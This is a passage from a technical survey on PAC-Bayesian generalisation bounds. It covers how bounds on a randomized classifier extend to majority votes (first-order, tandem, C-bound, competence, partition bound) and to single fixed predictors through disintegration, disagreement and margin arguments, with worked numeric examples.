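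Later work relaxes all three assumptions, usually by adding a term to the bound or requiring some knowledge about the data. A common approach is to learn the prior from one part of the sample and compute the bound on the rest. For unbounded losses, *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) proves a bound for the squared error with an added term that measures how heavily the loss varies under the prior. Evaluating this term requires assumptions about the noise in the data. For dependent data such as time series, most earlier bounds contain coefficients for the strength of the dependence, which are usually unknown. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) avoids these coefficients for processes that restart from time to time, so that the stretches between restarts are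 independent. Its bounds use the observed lengths of these stretches. If the average length is m, then n observations are equivalent to about n/m independent ones. One unknown term remains, which depends on how often very long stretches occur. It is negligible in many cases. Because it is the same for every hypothesis, a learner can ignore it when choosing a posterior, but a strict certificate must include it.

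## Proofs that carry the bound to the majority vote

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem bounds the risk of the randomized classifier, but most ensembles predict by majority vote. Extending the bound to the majority vote requires an inequality between the true risks of the two classifiers. Such inequalities, called oracle bounds, hold for every posterior and every data distribution, so applying one does not lower the confidence level. The learner needs data only to estimate the quantities on the right-hand side.

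G is the Gibbs risk, T the tandem loss, D the disagreement and L(MV) the risk of the majority vote. As before, W is the ρ-weight of the hypotheses that err on a random example, so G = E[W].

### Twice the Gibbs risk

The vote can err only where W ≥ 1/2, so Markov's inequality gives the first-order bound

L(MV) ≤ Pr(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ E[W]/(1/2) = 2G.

Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021) note in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* that Langford and Shawe-Taylor called this result "the folk theorem". In the running example with 10,000 training examples, the theorem doubles the Gibbs certificate of 0.107 to give a certificate of 0.214 for the vote.

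No smaller constant works for all posteriors. Take 2k + 1 hypotheses with equal weights. On a fraction q of the inputs the same k + 1 of them err together, and everywhere else all of them are right. The vote errs on the whole fraction q, while the Gibbs risk is only q(k + 1)/(2k + 1). The ratio of the vote's risk to the Gibbs risk is

(2k + 1)/(k + 1),

which is 1.5 for three voters, 1.91 for 21 and 1.98 for 101, and tends to 2. If a tie counts as an error, two voters reach the factor exactly: one is always right and the other errs on the fraction q.

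Since q can be arbitrarily small, every voter in such an ensemble can be accurate. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, use a construction of this kind to show that even a large average margin (the weight of the correct votes minus the weight of the wrong ones) does not rule out the factor of two.

At the opposite extreme, W is slightly below 1/2 on every example. The vote then never errs, while the randomized rule errs almost half the time and the bound 2G is close to 1. The first-order bound does not distinguish the two extremes, because G does not measure how often hypotheses err together. 2G is therefore a poor criterion for choosing weights, since minimising it moves weight to the few hypotheses with the lowest risks, even if they make similar mistakes.

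### The tandem bound

Shared errors enter through the second moment of W, which equals T. Since W ≥ 1/2 exactly when W² ≥ 1/4, Markov's inequality applied to W² gives the second-order bound of Masegosa and colleagues,

L(MV) ≤ 4T.

The first-order proof replaces a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 1/2, with the line 2w. The tandem proof replaces it with the parabola 4w². The parabola lies below the line for w < 1/2 and above it for w > 1/2, so examples where a minority errs add less to the tandem bound than to the first-order bound, and examples where a majority errs add more. Because T is at most G, the tandem bound is never more than twice the first-order bound.

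With two labels, two hypotheses disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability 2W(1 − W) on a given example. Writing W² as W − W(1 − W) and averaging gives T = G − D/2, and therefore

L(MV) ≤ 4G − 2D.

This is lower than 2G exactly when D > G. Estimating D requires no labels, but the estimate only helps with a great many unlabelled inputs. The certificate requires a lower bound on D, and because D is large in a useful ensemble, its estimate converges at the slow rate, while the estimate of a small tandem loss converges at the fast rate. As a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues expect the disagreement form to give a tighter bound only if the number of unlabelled inputs exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones. For 10,000 labelled examples, that means more than a hundred million unlabelled inputs.

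With more than two labels, two hypotheses can both be wrong and still disagree, so T can exceed G − D/2. For c labels, Theisen and colleagues prove that T is at most (2(c − 1)/c)(G − D/2).

Applying the kl theorem to pairs of hypotheses turns 4T into a certificate. The divergence between the distributions of pairs is 2KL(ρ‖π), so the complexity penalty doubles. Suppose that the empirical tandem loss in the running example is 0.01 and the empirical Gibbs risk is 0.05. On the sample, four times the tandem loss is 0.04, which is less than twice the Gibbs risk, 0.10. But the tandem bound gives a larger certificate, 0.27, than the first-order bound, which gives 0.21.

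### The C-bound

The tandem proof measures how far W is from zero. Any other reference point μ below 1/2 will do. If W ≥ 1/2, then (W − μ)² ≥ (1/2 − μ)², and hence

L(MV) ≤ E[(W − μ)²]/(1/2 − μ)² = (T − 2μG + μ²)/(1/2 − μ)².

Wu and colleagues introduced this parametric form. Setting μ = 0 returns the tandem bound. If G < 1/2, the best choice is μ = G − V/(1/2 − G), where V = T − G² is the variance of W. Substituting it gives

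L(MV) ≤ V/( V + (1/2 − G)² ).

This is the C-bound, an instance of the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which is the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. It is never looser than the tandem bound because it uses the best μ. Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues introduced it in 2006 in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote*. They also showed that V is the covariance between the errors of two hypotheses, averaged over all pairs drawn from ρ. A vote is therefore provably accurate if its voters do better than guessing on average and their errors have little covariance.

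With two labels, V + (1/2 − G)² equals 1/4 − D/2, and the bound becomes

L(MV) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2G)²/(1 − 2D).

It falls when the voters become more accurate and when they disagree more.

Germain and colleagues show that when D ≥ G, no bound that uses only G and D can be smaller than the C-bound. In this case, there is a distribution of W with the same mean and variance for which the vote's risk, counting ties as errors, equals the bound. Under this distribution, W is 1/2 with probability equal to the C-bound and takes a single lower value otherwise. When D < G, that lower value would have to be negative, which is impossible, and 2G is the smaller bound.

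### The bounds on five small ensembles

The values below assume two labels and equal weights. In the first four ensembles each voter has a risk of 1/3.

| Ensemble | Gibbs risk | First-order bound | Tandem bound | C-bound | True risk of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters, disjoint errors | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |
| Three identical voters | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.889 | 0.333 |
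| Three voters, independent errors | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.727 | 0.259 |
| 101 voters, independent errors | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.453 | 0.073 | 0.0003 |
| 21 voters, 11 of which err together on 10% of inputs | 0.052 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.100 |

When the three voters have disjoint errors, W is 1/3 on every input. Its variance is zero, so the C-bound gives the vote's true risk, which is also zero.

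The tandem bound is at its worst when all voters are identical, because T then equals G and the bound exceeds one. The C-bound is little better in this case. None of the three bounds shows that a majority vote of identical voters has the same risk as the randomized rule.

With independent voters, the tandem bound and the C-bound are lower than the first-order bound only when there are enough voters. With three, the first-order bound is still the lowest. As the number M of independent voters grows, T approaches G², so the tandem bound approaches 4G², which is 0.444 here. The C-bound goes to zero in proportion to 1/M, but the true risk of the vote falls exponentially, so even the C-bound is far too high for a large ensemble of independent voters.

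Real voters have usually learned from similar data and share some of their mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates how this affects the majority vote in a model of language-model ensembles. Each voter errs when a Gaussian score falls below a threshold, and every pair of scores has the same correlation r. As the number of voters grows, the vote's risk tends to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√r), where p is the risk of a single voter and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For p = 1/3, this limit is about 9% at r = 0.1 and 19% at r = 0.25. The limit approaches zero only as r does.

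### Why the C-bound is hard to estimate and minimise

The C-bound has unknown quantities in its denominator. With two labels the denominator is 1/4 − D/2, which approaches zero as D approaches its maximum of 1/2. According to Lacasse and colleagues, boosting, which combines many weak hypotheses, tends to produce votes with D near 1/2.

Suppose G is 0.45 and D is 0.494. The C-bound is then 0.17. If the learner knows D exactly but can certify only that G is at most 0.46, the C-bound rises to 0.47, while the tandem bound rises only from 0.81 to 0.85. The C-bound is still lower, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 0.64 to 0.38, and uncertainty about D would raise the C-bound further.

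A cleverer estimate is unlikely to remove the problem. If B is a certificate for the C-bound, rearranging the two-label form gives

G ≤ 1/2 − √( (1/4 − D/2)(1 − B) ),

so a tight certificate for the C-bound would also be a tight certificate for the Gibbs risk. Lacasse and colleagues tried this on a boosted vote that classified mushrooms, with D known almost exactly. Their best B implied a limit on G only about 0.5% below the usual PAC-Bayes limit, and they concluded that a much better B probably does not exist.

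Higher moments of W contain more information but are harder to estimate. Bastian and colleagues describe the binomial bound, which uses N independent draws from ρ. If W ≥ 1/2, the probability that at least half of the draws err is at least 1/2, so the vote's risk is at most twice the overall probability that at least half of the draws err. The distribution of N draws has divergence N·KL(ρ‖π), so the penalty grows with N.

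Minimising the C-bound over ρ is also awkward, because ρ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Germain and colleagues minimised the bound for two labels when the ensemble pairs every voter with one that always gives the opposite label. Their algorithm can shift weight only within each pair. Masegosa and colleagues object that it therefore cannot take weight away from a pair whose members are both poor classifiers.

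The denominator of the parametric form, (1/2 − μ)², contains nothing unknown, and the numerator needs only limits on T and G. The learner can alternate between improving μ and improving ρ, as with the parameter of PAC-Bayes-λ. Wu and colleagues also give a version that estimates the whole numerator at once and takes advantage of low variance. The parametric form still has the doubled divergence, however. In the running example, the best μ lowers the tandem certificate only in the third decimal place, and the first-order certificate is still the lowest.

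### When the vote is no worse than the randomized rule

How far apart can the two risks be? On an input x, a hypothesis drawn from ρ differs from the vote with probability 1 − m, where m is the weight of the winning label. Two independent draws differ with probability one minus the sum of the squared weights of all labels, and that sum is at most m. The randomized rule therefore differs from the vote no more often than two draws differ from each other. Since the losses can differ only where the predictions do,

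G − D ≤ L(MV) ≤ G + D.

Theisen and colleagues prove the left-hand inequality, and the right-hand one follows in the same way. If voters disagree on 1% of inputs, voting instead of randomizing changes the risk by at most one percentage point in either direction. Both inequalities are exact when the voters are identical. For the ensemble of 21 voters, G + D is 0.102, which is closer to the true risk of 0.100 than any bound in the table. G + D is below 2G when D < G, which is when the C-bound is of no use.

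This still allows the vote to be worse. To exclude that, Theisen and colleagues introduce a condition on the distribution of W. An ensemble is *competent* if, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

Pr( t ≤ W < 1/2 ) ≥ Pr( 1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t ).

In words, examples on which the share of wrong votes is below half by up to some amount must be at least as common as examples on which it is at or above half by up to the same amount. The ensemble of 21 voters violates this condition because the wrong votes win 11 to 10 on a tenth of the inputs, and no narrow wins for the correct label offset these losses.

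Competence implies L(MV) ≤ G. The condition states that W, restricted to examples where W < 1/2, exceeds any given level at least as often as 1 − W does on the remaining examples. The averages inherit this ordering:

E[ W·1[W < 1/2] ] ≥ E[ (1 − W)·1[W ≥ 1/2] ].

Adding E[ W·1[W ≥ 1/2] ] to both sides turns the left side into G and the right side into Pr(W ≥ 1/2), which is at least L(MV), so L(MV) ≤ G. The same argument with 2W² in place of W gives L(MV) ≤ 2T, which is half the tandem bound. With two labels, 2T equals 2G − D.

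The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If W is 0.6 on a tenth of the examples and 0.3 on the rest, the ensemble is not competent, yet the majority vote's risk is 0.1, below the Gibbs risk of 0.33.

Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, point out a defect. At t = 1/2 the condition requires that W never equal 1/2, and an ensemble with an even number of voters will often violate this. Their weaker condition, *semi-competence*, moves the value 1/2 to the other side:

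Pr( t ≤ W ≤ 1/2 ) ≥ Pr( 1/2 < W ≤ 1 − t ) for every t below 1/2.

Both conclusions still hold if the correct label never ties with a single wrong one. Changing the weights slightly ensures this and is equivalent to using a fixed rule for breaking ties, but the condition must then hold for the changed weights. For example, suppose two voters have equal weight, one is always right, the other is always wrong, and the rule favours the second. The Gibbs risk is then one half, but the vote always errs.

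Kim and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no condition with a number, the *polarization* η = Pr(W > 1/2)/T. Apart from ties, the vote's risk is at most ηT. Markov's inequality gives η ≤ 4, and competence improves this to η ≤ 2. Kim and colleagues conjecture that η is below 4/3 for independently trained neural networks that fit their training data perfectly. If this is true, the vote of such networks on a two-label problem has no higher risk than the randomized rule whenever D is at least half of G. The conjecture is unproved but agrees with most of their measurements.

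These conditions explain why voting rarely hurts, but they are awkward to use in a certificate. Checking competence or measuring η requires held-out labelled examples, which could instead be used to estimate the vote's risk directly. On such data, Theisen and colleagues found nearly all of their ensembles competent. They found only slight violations, on two language tasks with small test sets, and these may be noise.

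### An exact relation and the partition bound

A different approach starts from an equality. In *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (2025), Leblanc and Germain consider any fixed rule h, which may be the vote, a member of the ensemble or something else. Let b₁ be the average of W over the examples that h gets wrong, and b₀ its average over those that h gets right. Splitting the mean of W into these two groups gives

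G = b₁·L(h) + b₀·(1 − L(h)),

and, if b₁ and b₀ differ,

L(h) = (G − b₀)/(b₁ − b₀).

The relation is exact, but the difficulty now lies in b₀ and b₁. If h is one of the three voters with disjoint errors, W is 1/3 everywhere, so b₁ = b₀ and the formula breaks down. The formula is most useful when the randomized rule errs much more often on the inputs where h errs.

An upper limit on G and lower limits on b₀ and b₁ together give an upper limit on L(h), provided the limit on b₁ is larger than the limit on b₀. If h does not depend on the sample, a conditional version of the kl theorem gives the lower limits. Its effective sample size for b₁ is the number of training mistakes h makes. If h has a training error of 1% on 10,000 examples, only 100 examples are available for b₁, so the method works poorly for very accurate rules.

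For the vote, no estimate is necessary. Where the vote errs, W is at least 1/2, and W is never negative, so b₁ ≥ 1/2 and b₀ ≥ 0. Substituting these worst values returns L(MV) ≤ 2G. The *partition bound* improves on b₁ ≥ 1/2 by using the weights. W is always the total weight of some subset of voters, so where the vote errs it must be at least s, the smallest subset total that is not below 1/2. Hence

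L(MV) ≤ G/s.

For 2k + 1 equal weights, s is (k + 1)/(2k + 1), and the bound gives the ratio that the construction with k + 1 shared errors attains. The same construction works for any weights. If the voters in a subset with total weight s all err on the same inputs, and every voter is right elsewhere, the vote's risk is exactly G/s, so no bound that uses only G and the weights can be better.

With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the smallest subset total of at least one half is s = 0.6, and the factor is 1/s ≈ 1.67. If one voter has a weight of 0.9, the factor is 1.11, but the vote then repeats that voter's predictions. With many voters, some subset usually totals just over one half, so the factor is almost 2. Leblanc and Germain therefore adjust the weights after training, for example by setting the smallest ones to zero, which can make the vote less accurate. Finding s is a version of the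 partition problem, which is NP-complete, but they solve it with an existing integer-programming method. The inequality b₁ ≥ s holds with certainty for all weights, so the learner can choose the weights after seeing the data without changing δ.

The method also covers randomized rules that draw a vector of voting weights instead of a single voter. With two labels and a Gaussian distribution centred on the deterministic vote's weights, the random vote has some chance of error even where the deterministic vote is right. This gives b₀ a positive lower limit, which tightens the bound further, but the worst-case factor is still two.

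## Proofs that carry the bound to one fixed predictor

A majority vote requires evaluating every hypothesis with nonzero voting weight, which is impractical for large neural networks. Practitioners usually deploy a single network instead, either one drawn from the posterior ρ or the posterior's centre, the network whose weights are the average under ρ. A bound on the Gibbs risk does not directly cover either choice, because a posterior with low average risk can contain high-risk hypotheses, and its centre may be one of them. Proofs that extend the bound to a single predictor differ in their assumptions and in whether the amount by which they loosen the bound vanishes as the sample grows.

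### One draw, kept for good

Suppose the learner draws one hypothesis from ρ and keeps it. Markov's inequality converts a bound on the Gibbs risk into a weak bound on the risk of that hypothesis. In the running example (10,000 training examples, an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.05 and a divergence of 200), the Gibbs risk is at most 0.107, so at most half of the draws can have a risk of 0.214 or more. A bound that covers 95% of the draws would be 20 times the Gibbs bound, or 2.14, which is useless because risk cannot exceed 1. More data can lower the Gibbs bound, but it does not change the factor of 20.

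A disintegrated bound does much better because it uses the training error of the drawn hypothesis itself. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw together,

kl( L̂(h) ‖ L(h) ) ≤ [ ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem without the averages. The log-ratio ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) replaces KL(ρ‖π), which is the average of that log-ratio over ρ. If the drawn hypothesis has a training error of 0.05 and a log-ratio of 200, its risk is at most 0.107, the same bound as for the Gibbs risk.

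The proof is shorter than that of the original theorem. It starts with the product of e^(n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h))) and π(h)/ρ(h). The average of this product over draws from ρ equals the average of the exponential over draws from π, whose expectation over samples is at most 2√n. Markov's inequality, now applied to the sample and the draw together, shows that the product exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

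*Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (Viallard, Emonet and colleagues, 2024) traces such bounds to two 2007 works, one by Catoni and one by Blanchard and Fleuret. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) proved the general theorem behind the version above. *Occam's hammer* (Blanchard and Fleuret, 2007) takes any bound that holds for a single hypothesis fixed in advance and extends it to a random draw. Its version has ln(n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ) and divides the log-ratio by n − 1, which gives 0.108 in the example. One could also start from the exact binomial tail, the sharpest bound available for one hypothesis.

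The disintegrated bound covers only the posterior that a procedure chosen in advance produces from the sample, whereas the original theorem covers all posteriors at once. The procedure may search through thousands of posteriors, as long as the hypothesis is drawn afterwards. A learner who redraws until a hypothesis looks good must correct the bound. To pick the best of 1,000 draws, the learner can replace δ with δ/1,000, which adds ln 1,000, about 6.9, to the numerator and raises the bound only from 0.107 to 0.108.

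The log-ratio varies from draw to draw. Let the prior and posterior be Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every direction and centres v and w, and let the draw be w + ε. Then

ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ) = ‖w − v‖²/(2σ²) + ε·(w − v)/σ².

The first term is the divergence. The second has mean zero and standard deviation √(2·KL), which is 20 in the example. Most draws therefore have a log-ratio between 160 and 240, and at a training error of 0.05 the bound ranges from 0.100 to 0.114. This variation is harmless in a certificate. However, Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) found that it makes the bound hard to minimise during training, in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*.

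They replace the log-ratio with the Rényi divergence, a relative of KL that depends on the whole posterior and so does not change with the draw. For the Gaussians above, their bound is

kl( L̂(h) ‖ L(h) ) ≤ [ ‖w − v‖²/σ² + ln(16√n/δ³) ] / n.

The complexity term is now twice the KL divergence, and the bound in the example rises to 0.138. They estimate that the worse dependence on δ adds only about 0.002 to the bound for 5,000 examples, so the doubled divergence matters much more. Both increases vanish as n grows, if the divergence grows more slowly than n.

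For a Gibbs posterior, the log-ratio contains the normalising constant Z, which is usually intractable. Viallard, Emonet and colleagues avoid it by drawing a second hypothesis h′ from the prior and applying Markov's inequality to that draw too. With a uniform prior on a bounded set, λ(L̂(h′) − L̂(h)) replaces the log-ratio and can be computed from the two training errors, while the confidence term becomes ln(8√n/δ²). If λ is 1,000, the untrained h′ misclassifies half of the sample and the trained h misclassifies 5%, the complexity term is 450 and the bound is 0.144.

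A disintegrated bound makes no assumption about the form of the classifier, and it is barely looser than the bound for the randomized classifier. But it applies to the random draw w + ε, not to the centre w. With d weights, the distance between the two is typically about σ√d, so in a large network a draw is practically never close to the centre. A guarantee for the centre requires an argument that the noise does not matter.

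### Disagreement with the randomized rule

Let h₀ be any fixed predictor. If h₀ errs on an example, then a hypothesis h drawn from ρ either errs as well or gives a different label. Averaging over examples and draws gives

L(h₀) ≤ G + D(h₀, ρ),

where G is the Gibbs risk and D(h₀, ρ) is the probability that h₀ and a fresh draw from ρ disagree on a new input. The inequality holds for any number of labels. The limit G + D for the majority vote follows from it.

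Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, call this a standard comparison and show how to estimate the disagreement without labels. The learner fixes h₀ and ρ, then takes u fresh unlabelled inputs, draws a new hypothesis from ρ for each, and counts how often it disagrees with h₀. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true disagreement rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ′)/(2u)), where δ′ is the extra failure probability.

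If h₀ disagrees with the randomized rule on 3% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs and δ′ is 0.05, this margin is 0.012. The certificate for h₀ is then 0.107 + 0.03 + 0.012, about 0.149, with a total failure probability of at most 0.1. Inverting the kl divergence instead of using Hoeffding's inequality lowers the certificate to 0.141. If h₀ were the majority vote, doubling 0.107 would give a bound of 0.214.

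The estimation error vanishes as u grows, but the disagreement remains, however large the labelled sample. A learner can reduce the disagreement by giving the posterior less noise, but this raises the divergence. The inequality also counts every disagreement as a mistake by h₀. If h₀ is right wherever the two differ, its risk is G − D(h₀, ρ), and the bound overstates that risk by twice the disagreement.

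### Convex losses

If the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, as the squared error of a linear predictor is, then Jensen's inequality implies that the loss at the average weights w̄ is at most the average loss over ρ. Any PAC-Bayes bound on the average loss therefore also holds for w̄, the centre of ρ, without a correction term. For the squared error of a linear predictor, the average loss exceeds the loss at w̄ by the variance of the randomized predictor's predictions.

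The 0-1 loss is not convex, so the proof for a classifier replaces it with a convex loss that is never smaller. For a weighted vote between two labels, one choice is 1 minus the margin, where the margin is the total weight of the voters that are right minus the total weight of those that are wrong. This loss is linear in the voting weights and is at least 1 whenever the vote errs. A single voter has a margin of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so its substitute loss is 0 or 2, twice its 0-1 loss. Because of this doubling, Jensen's inequality gives the familiar result that the vote's risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk.

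In a neural network with several layers, the loss is usually not convex in the weights, even if it is convex in the outputs. When it is convex in the outputs, Jensen's inequality implies that averaging the outputs of many networks gives a loss no higher than the networks' average loss, but it doesn't give this bound for the network with average weights.

Users often want a bound in terms of the training loss of the centre w̄, which is usually lower than the average training loss over ρ. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives the convex bound in this form, with the difference between the two training losses as an added term. This difference measures how flat the loss is around w̄, and it need not vanish as n grows.

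Reducing the noise shrinks the flatness term but again increases the divergence. If the posterior has noise σ, a smooth loss typically gives a flatness term proportional to σ², and the square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound adds a term proportional to 1/(σ√n). Their sum is smallest when σ is proportional to n^(−1/6), and it then falls as n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2).

### Margins of a linear classifier

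If a classifier gets its training examples right by a wide margin, moderate noise in its weights changes few predictions. Langford and Shawe-Taylor (2002) used this to derive a bound in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*. Let the fixed classifier output the sign of w·x, where w and every input x have length 1. The margin on an example is y(w·x), where the label y is 1 or −1. Suppose the margin is 0.2 on each of 10,000 training examples.

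The prior is the Gaussian centred at zero with variance 1 in every direction, and the posterior is the same Gaussian shifted to μw. For a weight vector ŵ drawn from the posterior, y(ŵ·x) is Gaussian with mean 0.2μ and variance 1, so it is negative with probability F̄(0.2μ), where F̄ is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. For μ = 10, the empirical Gibbs risk is therefore F̄(2), about 0.023. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is μ²/2 = 50. With δ = 0.05, the right side of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem is 58.3/10,000, and inverting the binary kl divergence bounds the Gibbs risk by 0.0427.

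For a vector ŵ drawn from the posterior, ŵ·x is distributed symmetrically about μ(w·x), so more than half of the drawn vectors predict the sign of w·x whenever w·x ≠ 0. The posterior's majority vote is therefore the fixed classifier itself, and its risk is at most twice the randomized classifier's bound of 0.0427, or about 0.085.

The fixed classifier does not depend on μ, and the theorem covers all posteriors, so the learner can choose μ after seeing the data.

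| Length μ | Empirical Gibbs risk | Divergence | Bound on the Gibbs risk | Bound on the fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.159 | 12.5 | 0.183 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 50 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| 16 | 0.0007 | 128 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| 30 | below 10⁻⁸ | 450 | 0.045 | 0.090 |

The best length for the vector is about 16, because noise has too much influence on a shorter vector and a longer one lies too far from the prior. Langford and Shawe-Taylor used a posterior that is Gaussian in the directions perpendicular to w but has only the upper tail of a Gaussian along w. Its divergence from the prior is ln(1/F̄(μ)), about 53 at μ = 10, so the result is similar.

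The number of weights does not appear in the calculation. Halving the margin requires a vector twice as long for the same empirical Gibbs risk, which quadruples the divergence. When there are no margin errors, Langford and Shawe-Taylor put the bound on the randomized rule at roughly 9/(2γ²n) for margin γ and large n. With γ = 0.25, the bound falls below one half at around 200 examples.

Unlabelled inputs can be used here to avoid doubling the bound. On an input x, the fixed classifier disagrees with a randomly drawn classifier with probability F̄(μ|w·x|), which can be computed without a label or sampling. If 10,000 fresh inputs all have |w·x| = 0.2, the disagreement at μ = 16 is at most about 0.0015. This lowers the bound on the fixed classifier's risk from 0.033 to 0.018, with a total failure probability of 0.1.

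Doubling is a serious problem when the training error is large. If the example's classifier gets a fifth of the training set wrong, twice the Gibbs certificate is above one half. Langford and Shawe-Taylor therefore prove a second bound. They count a training example as an error if its margin is below γ, and choose the noise so that it moves a margin by more than γ/2 with probability at most ε. The proof first bounds how often a random draw has a margin below γ/2 on new data. If the fixed classifier errs on an input, a draw almost always has a margin below γ/2 there. The result is

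kl( L̂_γ + ε ‖ L(w) − ε ) ≤ [ ln( 1/F̄(2F̄⁻¹(ε)/γ) ) + 2 ln((n + 1)/δ) ] / n,

where L̂_γ is the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ.

When all margins are 0.2, the best choice of ε gives about 0.054, worse than the 0.033 from doubling. If a fifth of the examples violate the margin, the second bound gives about 0.33, while doubling gives about 0.52 if every violation counts as an error. Langford and Shawe-Taylor expected that a single theorem could do well in both cases. As n grows, ε can shrink, so the amount added to the bound by removing the randomness vanishes. This leaves L̂_γ, which can be well above the ordinary training error if many examples have small margins.

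### Margins of neural networks

In a network, noise passes through several layers, and no symmetry makes the posterior's vote equal to the network at its centre. The proofs keep the structure of Langford and Shawe-Taylor's second bound, but they need a new argument that noise rarely changes the margin, which is the network's output for the correct label minus its largest output for any other label.

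According to Lemire Paquin and colleagues, Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) restrict the posterior to weights whose outputs stay within γ/4 of the central network's outputs on every possible input. A margin is a difference between two outputs, so the margin of any network drawn from this posterior differs from the central network's by less than γ/2. Every drawn network therefore has a margin below γ/2 on inputs the central network misclassifies, and a margin above γ/2 on training examples where the central network's margin is above γ. A PAC-Bayes bound on the drawn networks' error at margin γ/2 thus gives a bound on the central network's error in terms of its training error at margin γ.

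This argument leaves no term that persists as n grows. Its drawback is a larger divergence, because the noise has to be harmless on the worst possible input, not just on typical ones. In a deep network, each layer can amplify the noise from the layers before it, so the admissible noise may be tiny and the divergence very large.

Banerjee and colleagues (2020) keep the whole Gaussian and accept that noise will sometimes change a margin by too much. Their bound includes a term of the form c₀·exp(−min(c₂γ², c₁γ)) for the probability of such a change. This term shrinks as the margin γ grows, but Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that it does not vanish as the sample size grows. Even with unlimited data, the bound would therefore stay above the training error at margin γ.

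For some architectures, a fixed network can be exactly the average of random networks. Biggs and Guedj (2022) used this to prove a margin bound for networks with one hidden layer whose units apply the Gaussian error function erf. If a unit outputs only the sign of its input and its weights have Gaussian noise, its average output is an erf function of the noiseless input. A fixed erf network can therefore be the average of random networks with sign units. Its margin is then the average of their margins, so the proof only needs a bound on how far a random network's margin is from this average.

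### Margins of votes

A majority vote is also a fixed predictor, and margins can improve on the factor of two for it. The oldest such argument, by Schapire and colleagues (1998), compares the vote with a small random copy of it. It draws N hypotheses from ρ and gives them equal weights. On any input, the copy's average prediction differs from the original's by more than γ/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−γ²N/8). If the original class is finite and contains M hypotheses, there are at most M^N copies, so a union bound over all of them adds a term of order √(N·ln M/n). With N proportional to (ln n)/γ², both costs vanish as n grows:

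L(MV) ≤ L̂_γ + c·√( ln M·ln n/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ),

where L̂_γ is the fraction of training examples on which the vote's margin is at most γ, and c is a constant.

The proof gives away more than it has to. It counts the examples on which copying makes the vote look better on new data, and those on which copying makes it look worse on the sample, but drops two compensating terms of the opposite sign. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, keep these terms. The cost of copying on new data then largely cancels against its cost on the sample. Together with sharper concentration inequalities, this gives a bound that matches an earlier lower bound up to a constant, except possibly when the sample is exponentially large in a power of M. If every training margin exceeds γ, the excess is proportional to

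ln M·ln(γ²n/ln M)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n.

Larsen and Schalburg leave the constant unspecified, so their theorem settles the rate but cannot be used to compute a certificate. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, prove nearly the same rate for infinite classes with VC dimension d, with d in place of ln M. Their proof uses a second, imaginary sample and a finite set of votes that approximates all others on both samples. It does not start from a PAC-Bayes bound on a randomized classifier, so margin guarantees for votes can be proved without one.

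For actual numbers, a change of posterior helps more than a better rate. Biggs, Zantedeschi and Guedj (2022), in *On Margins and Generalisation for Voting Classifiers*, draw a whole vector of voting weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that sum to one. Its mean is the vector of the fixed vote, and a number κ > 0 sets how tightly the draws cluster around it. Let D_κ be the divergence from a uniform prior over weight vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all votes and all κ at once, L(MV) − b is at most the largest q for which

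kl( L̂_γ + b ‖ q ) ≤ [ D_κ + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n, where b = exp(−(κ + 1)γ²/4).

The penalty b does not depend on the number of voters. With two labels, only the total weight of the voters that are correct on a given example matters. Under a Dirichlet distribution, the spread of that total depends only on its mean and κ.

Suppose 100 voters have equal weights, there are 10,000 training examples, and margins are just above 0.2, so correct votes win by slightly more than 60 to 40. With κ = 800, the penalty is 0.0003, the divergence is 66 and the limit on the vote's risk is about 0.009. An earlier PAC-Bayes margin bound, in a sharpened form that Biggs and colleagues give, multiplies ln 100 by 8·(ln n)/γ² and gives 0.57 for the same vote.

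Equal weights favour the Dirichlet bound because they lie at the centre of the uniform prior. If any voter has zero weight, the divergence is infinite and only the older bound is informative. For fixed positive weights, the penalties from b and the divergence vanish as n grows, because κ can increase in proportion to ln n. This makes b as small as required, while the divergence grows only with the logarithm of κ.

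### Smooth losses

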